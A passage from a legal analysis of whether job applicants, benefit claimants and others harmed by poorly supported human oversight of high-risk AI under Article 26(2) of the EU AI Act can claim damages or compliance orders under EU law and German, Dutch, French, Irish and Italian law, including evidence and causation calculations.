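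The air pollution ruling raises a different difficulty, because the Court recognised that individuals help make EU law effective but allowed them only to demand compliance. The Court was applying the conditions for state liability, so the ruling does not directly govern a claim against a private employer, but it would govern a claim for damages against a welfare office under those EU rules. Someone wrongly refused a benefit would have to show that Article 26(2) was intended to confer rights on individuals, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused the loss.

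Sierek accepts that a claim may be unnecessary if authorities have extensive powers of control and the law contains no hint of private enforcement. A company would argue that the oversight duty fits this description.

### The case against an individual right

The company's lawyer would probably begin with the wording of Article 26(2), which mentions only the deployer and the overseers. If it gives anyone a right to training and support, the recruiter, as an overseer, has a better textual claim than the applicant.

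The legislature mentioned affected people elsewhere in Article 26. Paragraph 7 requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and paragraph 11 requires notice to affected people. Article 86 expressly gives them a right to an explanation. Because the drafters named affected people in these provisions but not in Article 26(2), a court can reasonably infer that the omission was deliberate.

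The AI Act provides for fines, complaints and consumer actions, but it has no clause giving a right to compensation. EU legislators had included such a clause in the GDPR and in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, although the latter refers to national law for the details. In *Schmitt*, the absence of a compensation clause counted heavily against the patient.

The Act's purpose also supports the company. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes the Act as built on Europe's product safety regime, which mainly regulates what businesses must do to put products on the market. *Regulation 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) refers to protecting "public interests", which sounds much like the general objective that defeated JP. In *Recital 170* (European Union, 2024), the legislature assumed that other laws already provide effective remedies,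 so it had little reason to add a new one without saying so.

The comparison with air pollution particularly weakens the case for an individual right. Those directives specified the permitted concentration of each pollutant in micrograms per cubic metre, and JP still had no right to damages. Article 26(2) is less precise, since it requires "necessary" support and leaves the company free to organise its resources. A court that found no right under the exact pollution limits would need a good reason to find one here.

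The applicant can answer several of these points. The Court required private claims to be available in both *Muñoz* and *Mercedes-Benz*, although the rules in *Muñoz* provided for official checks and the car legislation in *Mercedes-Benz* provided for penalties. In *Mercedes-Benz*, it even relied on the requirement that penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, which the AI Act also contains. The link with product safety also settles little because, as Sierek notes, product safety rules generally protect individuals under German law.

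Pavlidis (2026) adds that the Act makes fundamental rights part of its legal obligations. That distinguishes it from a purely technical standard. But health is as personal as fundamental rights are, and the Court still treated protecting it from air pollution as a general objective.

The applicant's better point is that polluted air affects everyone in the area, whereas a hiring system assesses named people one by one. The company has a list of the 400 people its oversight was supposed to protect. This makes it easier to identify who would hold the right, but it does not show that the legislature intended to grant it.

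### Too many lawsuits or too few

Lawyers who oppose private claims also worry that such claims would deter companies from lawful conduct. Sierek calls this over-deterrence, and the danger is greatest when businesses cannot tell in advance what is lawful. The EU's digital laws are new and full of uncertain terms, so a company may give up a lawful tool because the expected cost of defending it in court exceeds the expected benefit.

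If each of the 400 rejected applicants could claim €500, one afternoon of careless review would expose the company to €200,000 in claims, plus legal costs. Its lawyers could not confidently say whether 36 seconds per CV was too little and two minutes enough. The company might stop using the software, even if it ranked most candidates more fairly than an unaided recruiter would. That would be an odd result, because the law is also meant to support innovation.

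The example exaggerates the risk, since most of those applicants would struggle to show that better oversight would have changed anything. Lawsuits can also reduce the uncertainty that makes them dangerous because, as Sierek acknowledges, private enforcement produces more judgments, which helps clarify the law. After a few rulings on what "necessary support" means, companies would know better what they had to provide.

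The opposing risk is under-enforcement. An authority that inspects an employer sees its paperwork, but does not watch the recruiter make 400 individual decisions. Even a complaint only gives the authority another case to handle. Wolters Kluwer similarly argues that, under the Act's copyright rules, the right to complain does not remove the bottleneck of official enforcement.

Limited budgets could restrict enforcement further. Poland's digital ministry planned a fully independent AI authority but scaled the plan back after the finance ministry objected to the cost, according to the think tank interface. The authority would now depend on the digital ministry for operational support. Consumer organisations may not be able to make up for weak public enforcement, because collective actions are expensive and hard to fund, according to Tech Policy Press.

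None of this yet proves that EU law requires a private claim. The principle of effectiveness demands only a reasonable minimum of enforcement, and in *Genil 48* and *Schmitt* the Court left it to national courts to apply that standard. Those courts would need evidence of whether and how authorities enforce the oversight duty, which cannot exist before December 2027. If a country's authorities ignored every complaint about oversight for several years, a claimant there would have a much stronger argument than if she had sued as soon as the duty applied.

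Both worries are easier to reconcile if the claimant seeks compliance instead of money. An order to train the recruiter costs the company roughly what it should have spent anyway, and that cost is not multiplied by 400. The claimants in *Muñoz* wanted this kind of remedy, and the Court left it open to JP.

The applicant might still lack a sufficient interest in such an order once the vacancy is filled. An employee whom similar software assesses every three months would find it easier to show one, because poor oversight would continue to affect her. So would someone whose benefits a welfare office regularly reviews using a risk score.

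### Why the duty to inform is a stronger candidate

Article 26(11) is much easier to read as an individual right than Article 26(2), because it specifies both the deployer who owes the notice and the people who receive it. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *User/subject right in Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* classifies Article 26(11) as a right. That classification is the natural reading, though it does not bind a court.

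| | Oversight, Article 26(2) | Notice, Article 26(11) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives what the deployer must provide | Its own overseers | The people subject to the system |
| Room for judgement | Considerable, because of "necessary" | Little, apart from the form of the notice |
| Who can easily notice a breach | An inspector who asks for the files | The affected person, once she learns about the system |
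| Closest precedent in her favour | *Muñoz* | *Mercedes-Benz* |

A court could order the company to send the missing notice without ruling on its staffing. The right to this notice is the easiest to establish, but it would usually bring little compensation, because an applicant rarely loses money just from not knowing that software ranked her CV. The notice can still lead her to request an explanation, which she might otherwise never do.

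The applicant could also try to use Article 26(11) to strengthen her claim under Article 26(2). In *Mercedes-Benz*, the Court found that the ban on defeat devices, read alone, had only a general environmental aim. It recognised the buyer's right by reading the ban together with the rules on the certificate. She could argue that the Article 26(11) notice links the company to her as the certificate links the manufacturer to the buyer, so the oversight rules protect her personally.

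This is the most inventive argument available to her, and I would not expect a judge to dismiss it out of hand.

The certificate assures the buyer that the car complies with EU law, but the notice only discloses that a high-risk system is in use, so an applicant who receives the notice can hardly claim that the company promised her competent oversight. Her claim would be stronger if the company had added that trained recruiters review every decision, so cautious companies have a reason to leave such statements out.

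The stronger reading is that Article 26(2) does not give individuals a right to damages. The contrast with Article 26(11) and the result in the air pollution case are hard to overcome, and the main argument for damages depends on enforcement failures that nobody can yet demonstrate. The arguments are more evenly balanced on whether individuals can seek an order to comply, because *Muñoz* allowed a civil claim under rules that also did not specify who could sue.

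### How the question could reach the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice would have to decide whether Article 26(2) protects affected people individually or only through the general aims of the Act. If it protects them individually, the Court would also have to decide whether EU law requires compensation or leaves that to member states. The answer could well differ for public and private deployers, since state liability has its own conditions.

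Individuals cannot put these questions to the Court themselves. A national court has to refer them, but a lower court can do so. In *Mercedes-Benz*, a single judge at the regional court in Ravensburg made the reference, although Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already taken the view that the emissions rules did not protect a buyer's economic interests. A lower-court judge who doubted the prevailing view of Article 26(2) could likewise refer the question.

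A ruling would take time, however. The Ravensburg judge referred the case in February 2021, and the Court answered in March 2023, nine years after QB bought the car. Schmitt's case took 22 months from reference to judgment, and the savers' case took almost 29. The oversight duty starts to apply only in December 2027, so a ruling on it before 2030 would be quick.

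## Could an affected person claim damages under national law?

A person harmed by poor oversight would probably find it easiest to argue for damages in France, and harder in the Netherlands and Germany. In Ireland, she would probably have little chance of success if she lost only money. Article 26 is the same in all four countries, but national law determines when a breach leads to compensation.

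Even where EU law requires a remedy, the damages claim itself comes from the member state's civil law, as Sierek explains. Micklitz and Sartor likewise treat the liability of deployers as a matter for national tort law, alongside EU product liability.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to harmonise part of the national liability rules. *Buitencontractuele aansprakelijkheid van producenten van AI-systemen* (de Graaf, 2023) explains that the directive would not have created a new claim, only helped with evidence in claims under national law. Its presumptions would not have applied where a system only advised a person who then acted, so they would not have helped a job applicant whose rejection was confirmed by a recruiter. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria* reports no replacement.

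### Germany and purely financial loss

Under Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must pay damages. The provision does not cover purely financial loss. If a hospital lets untrained staff oversee software that prioritises emergency patients, and a stroke goes unnoticed as a result, the patient has suffered an injury to her health and can sue without having to show that Article 26 protects her.

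The rejected applicant, by contrast, might stay unemployed for longer and lose €15,000 in wages. Lawyers call this pure financial loss because it does not follow from an injury to her body or property. German law restricts compensation for such loss when the cause is mere negligence, since one careless act can cost many people money. For example, a lorry driver who damages a bridge has to pay for the bridge, but not for the sales lost by shops across the river.

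Section 826 covers financial loss only if the defendant caused it intentionally and in a way that offends common decency, and a rushed recruiter meets neither condition. The remaining route in tort is Section 823(2), which allows recovery of financial loss if the defendant breached a protective statute meant to prevent it. A tort claim by someone who loses a job, a loan or an insurance policy can therefore depend entirely on whether Article 26(2) counts as a protective statute. That classification could also support an injunction, because German courts grant injunctions against continuing breaches of protective statutes.

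A German court would ask whether the oversight duty protects individuals, whether it covers this claimant and this kind of harm, and whether allowing a damages claim would fit the wider system of liability law.

The applicant has a reasonable case that the Act is a protective statute, since such a statute may serve public interests as long as it also protects individuals. According to Recital 93 of the Act, deployers play a critical role in protecting fundamental rights and are best placed to know which people a system is likely to affect.

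As for the second, the software ranked her, so she is the kind of person the duty is meant to protect. Whether it protects her wages is less certain. Recital 57 helps her because it classes hiring systems as high-risk on the ground that they may appreciably affect people's "future career prospects" and "livelihoods". The company would reply that the recital explains why the Act covers hiring but does not address who can claim damages for bad oversight.

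The diesel cases show that compensation can depend on the kind of harm. After the EU ruling in *Mercedes-Benz*, the Federal Court of Justice accepted in June 2023 that the emissions rules protect individual car buyers. But it did not let buyers return the car for a full refund under Section 823(2), and it limited compensation to between 5% and 15% of the purchase price, or €1,500 to €4,500 for a €30,000 car. A court could similarly accept that Article 26(2) protects applicants and still refuse to compensate them for lost salary.

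The third point is the hardest for her. The German legislature decided against general liability for negligently caused financial loss, and Sierek notes that this makes the Federal Court of Justice cautious about recognising protective statutes. If every duty in every EU regulation counted as a protective statute, the legislature's decision would have little effect.

### What German scholars make of the AI Act

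Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use the output properly. Most German commentators who have considered the article treat it as a protective statute, according to Sierek, who cites Theis, Grützmacher and Spindler among others. They can argue that transparency also benefits the people a system affects, and point to the AI Act's roots in product safety law.

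Wolters Kluwer reaches the same result for the copyright duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It argues that liability fits the wider system because the legislature wanted effective penalties and a high level of protection for fundamental rights, including copyright. Part of that argument would also help the applicant. But the preamble states that the summary of training data should help copyright holders enforce their rights, while no comparable passage links Article 26(2) to lawsuits by applicants.

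According to Sierek, Hellgardt and Wagner argue that courts must read Section 823(2) in the light of EU law, and Theis and Linardatos take the same view for the AI Act. On this view, if EU law requires private enforcement, the breached rule counts as a protective statute even if it does not meet the usual German conditions. This would make claims for damages much easier.

Sierek thinks this goes too far, because if member states can generally choose how to enforce EU law, they must also be able to choose what form a damages claim takes. A court should therefore first apply national law in the ordinary way. It should stretch the most suitable national provision, often Section 823(2), only if the ordinary result leaves EU law without enough force.

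Sierek applies this method to Article 13. The company that licenses the ranking software has a contract with the vendor, so it can claim damages under Section 280(1), the general rule on breach of an obligation. An applicant harmed by poor transparency has no contract with the vendor and would have to rely on Section 823(2). Sierek rejects that claim because nothing in the text suggests that the legislature wanted vendors to compensate third parties for financial loss, and recital 72 mainly concerns what the provider owes the deployer. Above all, allowing the claim would make vendors liable, even for slight negligence, to an unmanageable number of people whose losses they could hardly foresee.

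According to Sierek, EU law does not change the outcome, because claims by deployers provide the minimum enforcement it requires. Deployers usually lose money when a system is opaque, so they have a reason to sue.

### Whether the same reasons defeat a claim under Article 26

Sierek does not analyse Article 26(2) in this way. The footnote that lists it as a candidate for private damages also lists Article 13, under which Sierek denies third parties a claim. Inclusion in the footnote therefore means that somebody should be able to sue, but not necessarily the affected person.

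The legislature's silence counts against her just as much under Article 26(2) as under Article 13. The other reasons carry over badly:

- Recital 72 looks to the relationship between vendor and company, whereas recital 93 connects the deployer's role to the people affected.
- A vendor with 2,000 customers cannot know how many applicants its software will rank, but the company has a list of 400 names. It may not know how much each of them could lose, but it can at least count them.
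- Under Article 13, the company can sue in place of the applicant. Under Article 26(2), nobody can. The vendor loses nothing if the recruiter is untrained, and the recruiter has lost an afternoon.

The last difference matters most, because Sierek could leave third parties without a claim under Article 13 only if someone else could sue. It is uncertain whether EU law requires any private claim for breaches of Article 26(2). If it does, the affected person is the obvious claimant, and Sierek's method, applied consistently, supports giving her a claim unless German law already offers her another way to sue.

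### A job application as a legal relationship

An affected person may well be able to claim damages under Section 280(1) of the German Civil Code, which requires a special relationship between the parties but not a signed contract. Under Section 311(2), such a relationship can arise when people begin negotiating or prepare to make a contract, and a job application is a standard example. From then on, each side must take account of the other's interests, including financial ones.

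Sierek reads Article 13 as specifying what a vendor owes its customer under the licence contract. A court could similarly read Article 26(2) as specifying the care that an employer using ranking software owes its applicants. An applicant would then avoid the dispute about protective statutes and have less to prove. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide to AI law, German law presumes fault once a claimant has shown a breach of contract, and the same rule applies to pre-contractual duties. The employer would also be liable for the recruiter's negligence as if it were its own.

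Only people who had dealt with the company could claim, which meets Sierek's concern about unmanageable liability. That would include a customer applying to a bank for a loan, but not someone in a CV database whom an employer never contacted because the software had put her at the bottom of a search.

The company has a good answer, though, because private employers in Germany generally don't have to read applications. As long as the company obeys discrimination law, it can interview the first 20 applicants and reject the rest unread. If it may ignore her CV completely, the applicant will struggle to explain why spending only 36 seconds on it violates a duty towards her.

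She could reply that an employer who interviews the first 20 applicants has not used a high-risk system, and that the AI Act imposes duties on employers who choose to use one. I find this persuasive as a reason for the oversight duty, but less so as a reason for paying her damages. The company's argument would be much weaker coming from a public authority, because Article 33(2) of Germany's constitution entitles Germans to equal access to public office based on aptitude, qualifications and achievement.

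People who claim benefits would use another rule. Under Section 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the constitution, the state is liable, including for financial loss, if an official negligently breaches a duty owed to the injured person. A welfare office owes each benefit claimant a lawful decision on their case. Someone wrongly refused housing benefit because a caseworker had confirmed a false risk score might therefore not need to rely on Article 26. They must first use the available remedies, such as an objection, or they may lose the claim for damages.

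Sierek also mentions unfair competition law, which mainly helps competitors. A recruitment agency that pays people to read every CV could try to sue a rival that saves money by neglecting oversight. The agency would have to persuade the court that Article 26(2) regulates market conduct, and the rejected applicants would receive nothing.

### The Netherlands

Dutch law has no special barrier to claims for pure financial loss. Under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, breaching a statutory duty is unlawful, and the person responsible must compensate the resulting loss if the breach is attributable to them. The main limit is the relativity requirement in Article 6:163, under which no damages are owed if the breached rule does not protect against the loss the claimant suffered.

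The requirement applies to the claimant, the type of loss and how the loss came about. In its 2004 judgment on the *Linda*, a barge that sank after the authorities wrongly certified it as sound, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected a claim against the state by people who had suffered damage. The court accepted that the inspection rules promoted safe shipping, but held that they did not protect an essentially unlimited group of third parties against financial loss that could arise in largely unforeseeable ways.

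That closely resembles Sierek's objection to claims under Article 13, and the company would certainly cite it. The applicant would answer that the state had only inspected the barge, while the company itself rejected her, and that missing out on a job is the most foreseeable result of misreading a CV. Recital 57 is more useful to her in the Netherlands than in Germany, because a Dutch court that accepted livelihoods as a protected interest would not then have to ask whether liability for financial loss suits the wider system. Her chances of passing the relativity test are perhaps about even.

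Even if the applicant fails this test, she may have a second argument. In 1958, licensed dentists in the Netherlands sued an unlicensed competitor. The licensing law protected patients, not dentists' incomes, so the dentists could not base their claim directly on it. But the Supreme Court accepted that breaking the law could count towards a breach of the unwritten duty of care that the competitor owed them. The applicant could similarly argue that a company that ignores Article 26(2) breaches the duty of care it owes to people whose applications it has invited.

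De Graaf confirms that product safety rules can shape the standards of Dutch private law, and names Article 6:162 as one basis for suing the professional user of an AI system when there is no contract. Strict liability for dangerous objects under Article 6:173 is less promising because it requires a movable thing, and ranking software on a vendor's server is probably not one.

De Graaf criticised the EU for paying so little attention to users' liability. In October 2020 the European Parliament had proposed strict liability, up to a maximum amount, for both developers and users of high-risk systems, but the Commission did not take this up. The argument for making users liable is that they profit from the system, are easy to find, and can insure themselves or pass the cost on to the developer. The usual objection to user liability fails when the problem is oversight. The objection is that the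 developer can prevent harm most cheaply because only it can change the software, but a software update cannot give a recruiter more time.

### France

The French rules are the most generous of the four. Under Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage to another person must repair it, and Article 1241 extends this to negligence. French courts generally treat the breach of a statutory duty as a fault in itself. They do not normally ask whether the legislature meant the rule to protect the claimant, and they compensate financial loss on the same terms as other loss, provided it is certain and direct.

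The applicant would therefore argue that Article 26(2) required the company to provide a trained and properly supported recruiter, that it did not, and that she lost money as a result. A French court might deal only briefly with whether the duty protects individuals, a question that could take up most of a German judgment. The court would still have to find that the recruiter's support fell short of what was "necessary", and a sceptical judge could reject the claim on causation.

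French scholars do not all agree that an affected person can claim damages under national law. Now that the proposed AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn, Picart-Cartron (2026), in *AI and Personal Data Regulation*, sees product liability as the only option left for victims apart from claims under the GDPR.

This seems too narrow for claims against deployers. The restrictions on other claims that Picart-Cartron describes come from EU product liability law and concern producers of defective products. A company that gives its recruiter 36 seconds per CV is not such a producer, and the applicant's complaint is about how it organised its staff. Picart-Cartron does not examine whether Article 1240 covers that complaint, but does argue that people can pursue a complaint to an authority and a civil action in parallel, so the Act's public enforcement need not prevent the applicant from suing.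 She would normally have five years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.

French law offers the applicant another argument. In 2006, and again in 2020, the full court of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that someone who is not a party to a contract can rely on a breach of it as a fault if the breach caused them loss. If the vendor's licence requires the company to open every CV and handle no more than 30 an hour, the company breaches it by confirming 400 rejections in an afternoon. The applicant could try to rely on that breach although she has never seen the licence. The court's commercial chamber added in 2024 that a contract's limits on liability can also bind the outsider, so such a limit in the licence might reduce her damages.

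Claims against most public bodies go to the administrative courts, which apply their own rules on fault. A welfare office's breach of a legal duty will usually count as fault there too.

### Ireland

Irish law follows the common-law tradition, which has a separate tort of breach of statutory duty. A court asks whether the legislature intended people to be able to sue. If the statute does not expressly answer this, the court looks at its purpose and enforcement provisions. Where a statute creates a duty and sets a penalty or procedure for enforcing it, courts presume that the legislature intended no other remedy. Claimants can overcome the presumption if the duty exists to protect a limited class of people that includes them.

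The classic example is *Groves v Lord Wimborne*, an English judgment from 1898, when Ireland was still part of the United Kingdom. A boy working at an ironworks lost his arm in machinery that his employer had failed to fence off. Factory law provided for a fine of up to £100, but the boy had no right to any of it. The Court of Appeal let him sue because Parliament had imposed the duty to protect factory workers, and a fine that might not go to the injured worker was not an adequate remedy.

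The applicant could make a similar argument about fines under the AI Act. But workers near dangerous machines are a clearly limited class, while high-risk AI affects job applicants, borrowers, pupils, benefit claimants and migrants, which includes most of the population at some point. The Act also provides for fines of up to €15 million, a surveillance authority and a complaints procedure, which suggests that the legislature had thought about enforcement.

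Her best reply is that Article 85 expressly leaves other remedies untouched. This weakens the presumption but does not show that anyone intended a new remedy for breaches of Article 26(2). An Irish court would probably reject the claim unless the Court of Justice required a remedy, as it did in *Muñoz* after an English court had refused one.

An ordinary negligence claim is unlikely to help her either. In *Glencar Exploration v Mayo County Council* (2001), the Irish Supreme Court refused damages to a mining company that had spent heavily looking for gold before the council unlawfully banned mining in the area. Chief Justice Keane left open whether claimants can recover pure financial loss in negligence beyond a few established categories, such as careless advice. A careless rejection does not obviously belong to any of them.

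### Using the duty as a standard of care

A claimant may not need a right under Article 26(2) if she has another claim and only has to show carelessness. The duty then serves as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* noted in 2021 that litigants might ask national courts to consider the Act's standards in tort cases.

The patient with the undetected stroke could use the duty in this way in any of the four countries. The hospital already owes her careful treatment, and if it put an untrained nurse in charge of the software, Article 26(2) makes it difficult to argue that it took proper care. In Germany, the duty would also undermine a common defence. Under Section 831 of the Civil Code, an employer can escape liability for harm done by its staff if it proves that it selected and supervised them with proper care. A hospital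 that breached Article 26(2) by neglecting competence and training would have trouble proving this.

The hospital can meet the duty and still be negligent. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from Austria's telecoms regulator, notes that Article 26 does not affect a deployer's other obligations under EU or national law. If doctors in a department normally double-check every urgent scan, a hospital that skips the second check may be negligent even if its overseers have the training Article 26 requires.

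A claim in contract offers a similar route and can cover purely financial loss. Suppose an employer uses software to score its sales staff every three months and bases their bonuses on the scores. An employee who loses a €2,000 bonus because an untrained manager confirmed a faulty score can sue for the bonus if her contract entitles her to it. If the contract leaves the amount to the employer's judgement, she can argue that the employer did not exercise that judgement properly, and cite Article 26(2) in support.

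The company can also bind itself through its own promises. If a bank's loan terms say that "a trained adviser reviews every application", the bank owes the customer a fairly precise private duty, whereas its public duty is open-ended. A customer could then complain that no adviser looked at her application, which is easier to prove than a lack of "necessary" support. The promise has to form part of the contract or the negotiations, and vague advertising about "responsible AI" probably won't be enough.

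These routes work best for patients, employees and existing customers, who already have a relationship with the deployer or have suffered a physical injury. Job applicants have the weakest basis for a claim, although the German rule on pre-contractual duties may help them.

### Whether national AI laws add a claim

Member states could settle the question by granting a right to damages in their laws implementing the AI Act. Germany's bill, which was still going through parliament in spring 2026, does not appear to do so. Chambers describes it as covering only administrative enforcement. The law firm Heuking (2026) explains that the bill makes the Federal Network Agency the main authority and sets up a centre there to coordinate its work with other regulators.

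The German law implementing the AI Act does not mention damages, but this does not exclude a claim. The general rules still apply, and Section 823(2) exists for statutes that do not mention damages. A company could argue that the legislature would have created an express right to damages if it had wanted such lawsuits. Sierek notes that the legislature did create one in German competition law, for breaches of central duties in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms.

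Italy went further than Germany with Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, but it did not create a right to damages for poor oversight either. The law assigns civil cases about the functioning of AI systems to the ordinary tribunals, including smaller claims that justices of the peace would otherwise hear. It also gave the government a year to adopt decrees on several subjects, including the protection of injured people in civil liability cases. That protection is to include rules on the burden of proof that reflect the AI Act's risk categories.

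Such a decree could make an existing claim easier to win. Unless it also creates a new claim, the applicant would have to rely on Article 2043 of the Italian Civil Code, which requires compensation for "unjust" damage caused intentionally or negligently. Italian courts can award damages for purely financial loss under it, but she would have to show that the company harmed an interest the law protects, which again raises the question of whether Article 26(2) protects her chance of getting the job.

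The following table compares the routes for a rejected applicant who has lost only money. The prospects are predictions and assume that she can prove her loss and its cause.

| Country and route | What she must show about the oversight duty | Is pure financial loss recoverable? | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Section 823(2) | It protects her against this kind of loss, and liability fits the wider system | Yes, if the duty is a protective statute | Uncertain, probably below even |
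| Germany, Section 280(1) | It forms part of what an employer owes applicants before any contract | Yes | Arguable, but private employers may ignore applications |
| Netherlands, Articles 6:162 and 6:163 | It protects against the loss she suffered, or its breach shows a lack of due care | Yes | Roughly even |
| France, Article 1240 | The company breached it | Yes | Good |
| Ireland, breach of statutory duty | The legislature intended people like her to be able to sue | Yes, if the duty was meant to prevent it | Poor |
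| Ireland, negligence | It helps define reasonable care, once the company owes her a duty of care | Only in a few established categories | Poor |
| Italy, Article 2043 | It protects an interest of hers that the company harmed | Yes, if the damage is "unjust" | Uncertain |

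## What would a claimant have to prove?

Even if a court lets the rejected applicant claim damages, she normally has to prove that the company breached its oversight duty, that she suffered a loss, and that the breach caused it. Proving the breach depends largely on getting the company's records. Causation is harder to prove, because she has to show what a better-supported recruiter would have done with her CV. New EU rules on product liability make some of this easier, but they don't cover the company's staffing or her lost wages.

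### Showing that the oversight was poor

The applicant needs evidence about the recruiter's competence, training, authority and support. She has her own CV and the rejection letter, but the company or the vendor holds almost everything else.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of rankings and confirmations | How long the recruiter spent on each candidate and whether he or she opened the CV | The company, or the vendor if the software runs on its servers |
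| Override records | Whether the recruiter ever departed from the ranking | The company or the vendor |
| Training records | What the recruiter had learned about the software, and when | The company |
| Targets, job descriptions and internal emails | Whether the recruiter had the time and the freedom to disagree | The company |
| Instructions for use | How much review the vendor considered necessary | Both |

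An average of 36 seconds per CV doesn't show how long the recruiter spent on the applicant's. A recruiter who gives 70 borderline candidates three minutes each and confirms the other 330 in the remaining half hour has the same average, and that might be a sensible way to work. The applicant's lawyer therefore needs the log entry for her CV as well as the total for the afternoon. Similarly, a record of no overrides is damaging only if the ranking contained mistakes. Her case was one, and if an expert found ten more garbled CVs in the same batch, the company would find that record much harder to explain.

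The logs may not contain the evidence the claimant needs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It expressly requires only remote biometric identification systems to log who checked the results. Ranking software could therefore comply even if its logs detail the scores but record very little about the recruiter.

The Act also gives injured people no right to see the logs. The Commission acknowledged this in a 2024 update of its AI liability proposal, which the Council of the European Union circulated to national delegations. An explanation under Article 86 may reveal the software's mistake, but probably not the recruiter's training file. For that she depends mostly on national procedure:

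- In Ireland, each side can obtain relevant documents from the other through discovery.
- French courts can order measures to secure evidence before a lawsuit if the claimant has a legitimate reason.
- Dutch law gives a party to a legal relationship, including one arising from a wrongful act, a right to inspect specific data if she has a sufficient interest.
- German courts can order a party to produce documents, but they do not allow a general search for useful ones. They may, however, expect the company to describe its internal procedures if she cannot know them.

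She should also act quickly, because the company may delete its logs after six months. The logs could be gone if she waits for an authority to answer her complaint and sues in the eighth month. If she asks the company in writing to keep them and it deletes them anyway, a judge may later hold that against the company.

### What better oversight would have changed

Suppose the software wrongly places 100 good candidates on the rejection list in a year. This figure and those that follow are illustrative. The actual recruiter catches 20 of the mistakes. A properly supported recruiter would catch 60, including the same 20. The applicant is one of the 80 people whose cases slipped through. Better oversight would have rescued 40 of them, so the probability that it would have rescued her is:

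(0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50, or 50%

An Irish court asks whether the claimant's version is more likely than not, so she loses if the probability is exactly 50%. If a properly supported recruiter would catch 70 of the 100 mistakes, better oversight would have caught 50 of the 80 that were missed, or 62.5%, and she passes the test.

The 60% of mistakes that good oversight catches include 20 in every 100 that even this recruiter noticed. Those 20 have to be subtracted because the mistake in the applicant's case was not among them. The 60% figure alone therefore does not prove her case.

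The all-or-nothing test can produce strange results. In the 60% case, poor oversight deprived 40 people of a fair review, yet none of the 80 can show that she was probably one of them. The threshold also depends on how bad the company's oversight was. If the recruiter caught none of the mistakes, a claimant need only show that proper oversight would have caught more than half of them. If the recruiter caught 40%, proper oversight would have had to catch more than 70%. A company with mediocre oversight may therefore be safer from lawsuits than one with no real oversight, even when it could easily have done better.

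The applicant's case is weakest if we assume that the better recruiter catches everything the actual one catches. If the two recruiters noticed mistakes independently, the better one would catch 60% of the 80 missed cases, and the applicant would pass. In practice, two people reading the same CVs tend to notice the same obvious mistakes, so the true probability is probably closer to 50%.

Nobody has figures like these for a particular employer's recruiters, and catch rates in experiments vary too much between tasks to be used instead. An expert could give trained recruiters a sample of the misread CVs, with enough time to review them, and count how many of the errors they catch. Evidence about the applicant's own case would be even better, because anyone who opened her CV could see that the software had missed ten years of experience. If proper oversight would catch 90% of mistakes that obvious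 and the actual recruiter caught 20% of them, the probability that proper oversight would have caught the one in her CV rises to 87.5%.

She may need that stronger evidence in Germany. Under Section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge must be convinced that a fact is true. The judge need not be absolutely certain, but a probability of 62.5% would not normally be enough. Section 287 relaxes the standard when the court determines the extent of the loss.

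Catching the mistake would only have put the applicant back among the serious candidates. Suppose she would have been one of five interviewees, each equally likely to get the job. Even if better oversight catches 70% of such mistakes, the probability that it would have got her the job is 62.5% × 20%, or 12.5%. She can therefore prove that she probably lost a fair review, but 12.5% is too low to prove that she probably lost the salary.

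Hiring cases are difficult because applicants compete for a single post. Someone wrongly refused housing benefit isn't competing with anyone, because the law determines what she should receive once a caseworker notices the mistake. A probability of 62.5% could be enough for her to recover the whole amount in a court that applies the more-likely-than-not test.

### Damages for a lost chance

Some courts compensate the loss of the chance itself. French courts do so if the claimant lost a real chance of a favourable outcome, and they award a share of what that outcome was worth. With €15,000 in lost wages and the same five candidates, the applicant's claim would come to the following:

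| Mistakes proper oversight would catch | Probability it would have caught hers | Probability she would have got the job | Value of the lost chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10% | €1,500 |
| 70% | 62.5% | 12.5% | €1,875 |
| 90% | 87.5% | 17.5% | €2,625 |

The English case *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911) is unusually close to the applicant's. Eva Chaplin was one of 50 finalists competing for 12 theatrical engagements, and the organiser failed to give her a reasonable opportunity to attend the selection. She could not show that she would have won, but the Court of Appeal upheld damages of £100. Unlike the applicant, Chaplin had a contract. Irish courts still give weight to English judgments from that period, but those judgments do not solve the applicant's problem with financial loss in negligence.

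Dutch courts also award damages for lost chances. The Supreme Court held in *Deloitte v Hassink* (2012), a case about tax advice, that the claimant must first prove that the error caused the loss of a chance. If a court treated the interview as the chance, the applicant would have to prove that proper oversight would have got her the interview. She would then receive 20% of €15,000, or €3,000, at a catch rate of 70%, but nothing at 60%. German courts generally do not compensate a lost chance as such.

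Damages for a lost chance compensate some people who would have lost anyway, which is the usual objection to them, but the all-or-nothing test does the same once the probability that better oversight would have helped passes 50%. Suppose 80 people are wrongly refused a benefit worth €1,000 each, and better oversight would have helped 50 of them. The all-or-nothing test would award the group €80,000, although the breach caused only €50,000 of the loss. If better oversight would have helped only 40, all 80 would get nothing. Paying each person in proportion to their lost chance makes total damages match the loss caused by the breach in both cases. But a single applicant would receive only €625 in the first case, which may not even cover a lawyer's fees.

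### What counts as harm

The applicant's lost wages come to €15,000 if the job paid €3,000 a month and she took five months longer to find an equivalent one. A court would deduct what she earned in the meantime, and the company could argue that she should have found work sooner. If a careful recruiter would also have rejected her, she has no loss that damages can compensate, even if her CV received little attention.

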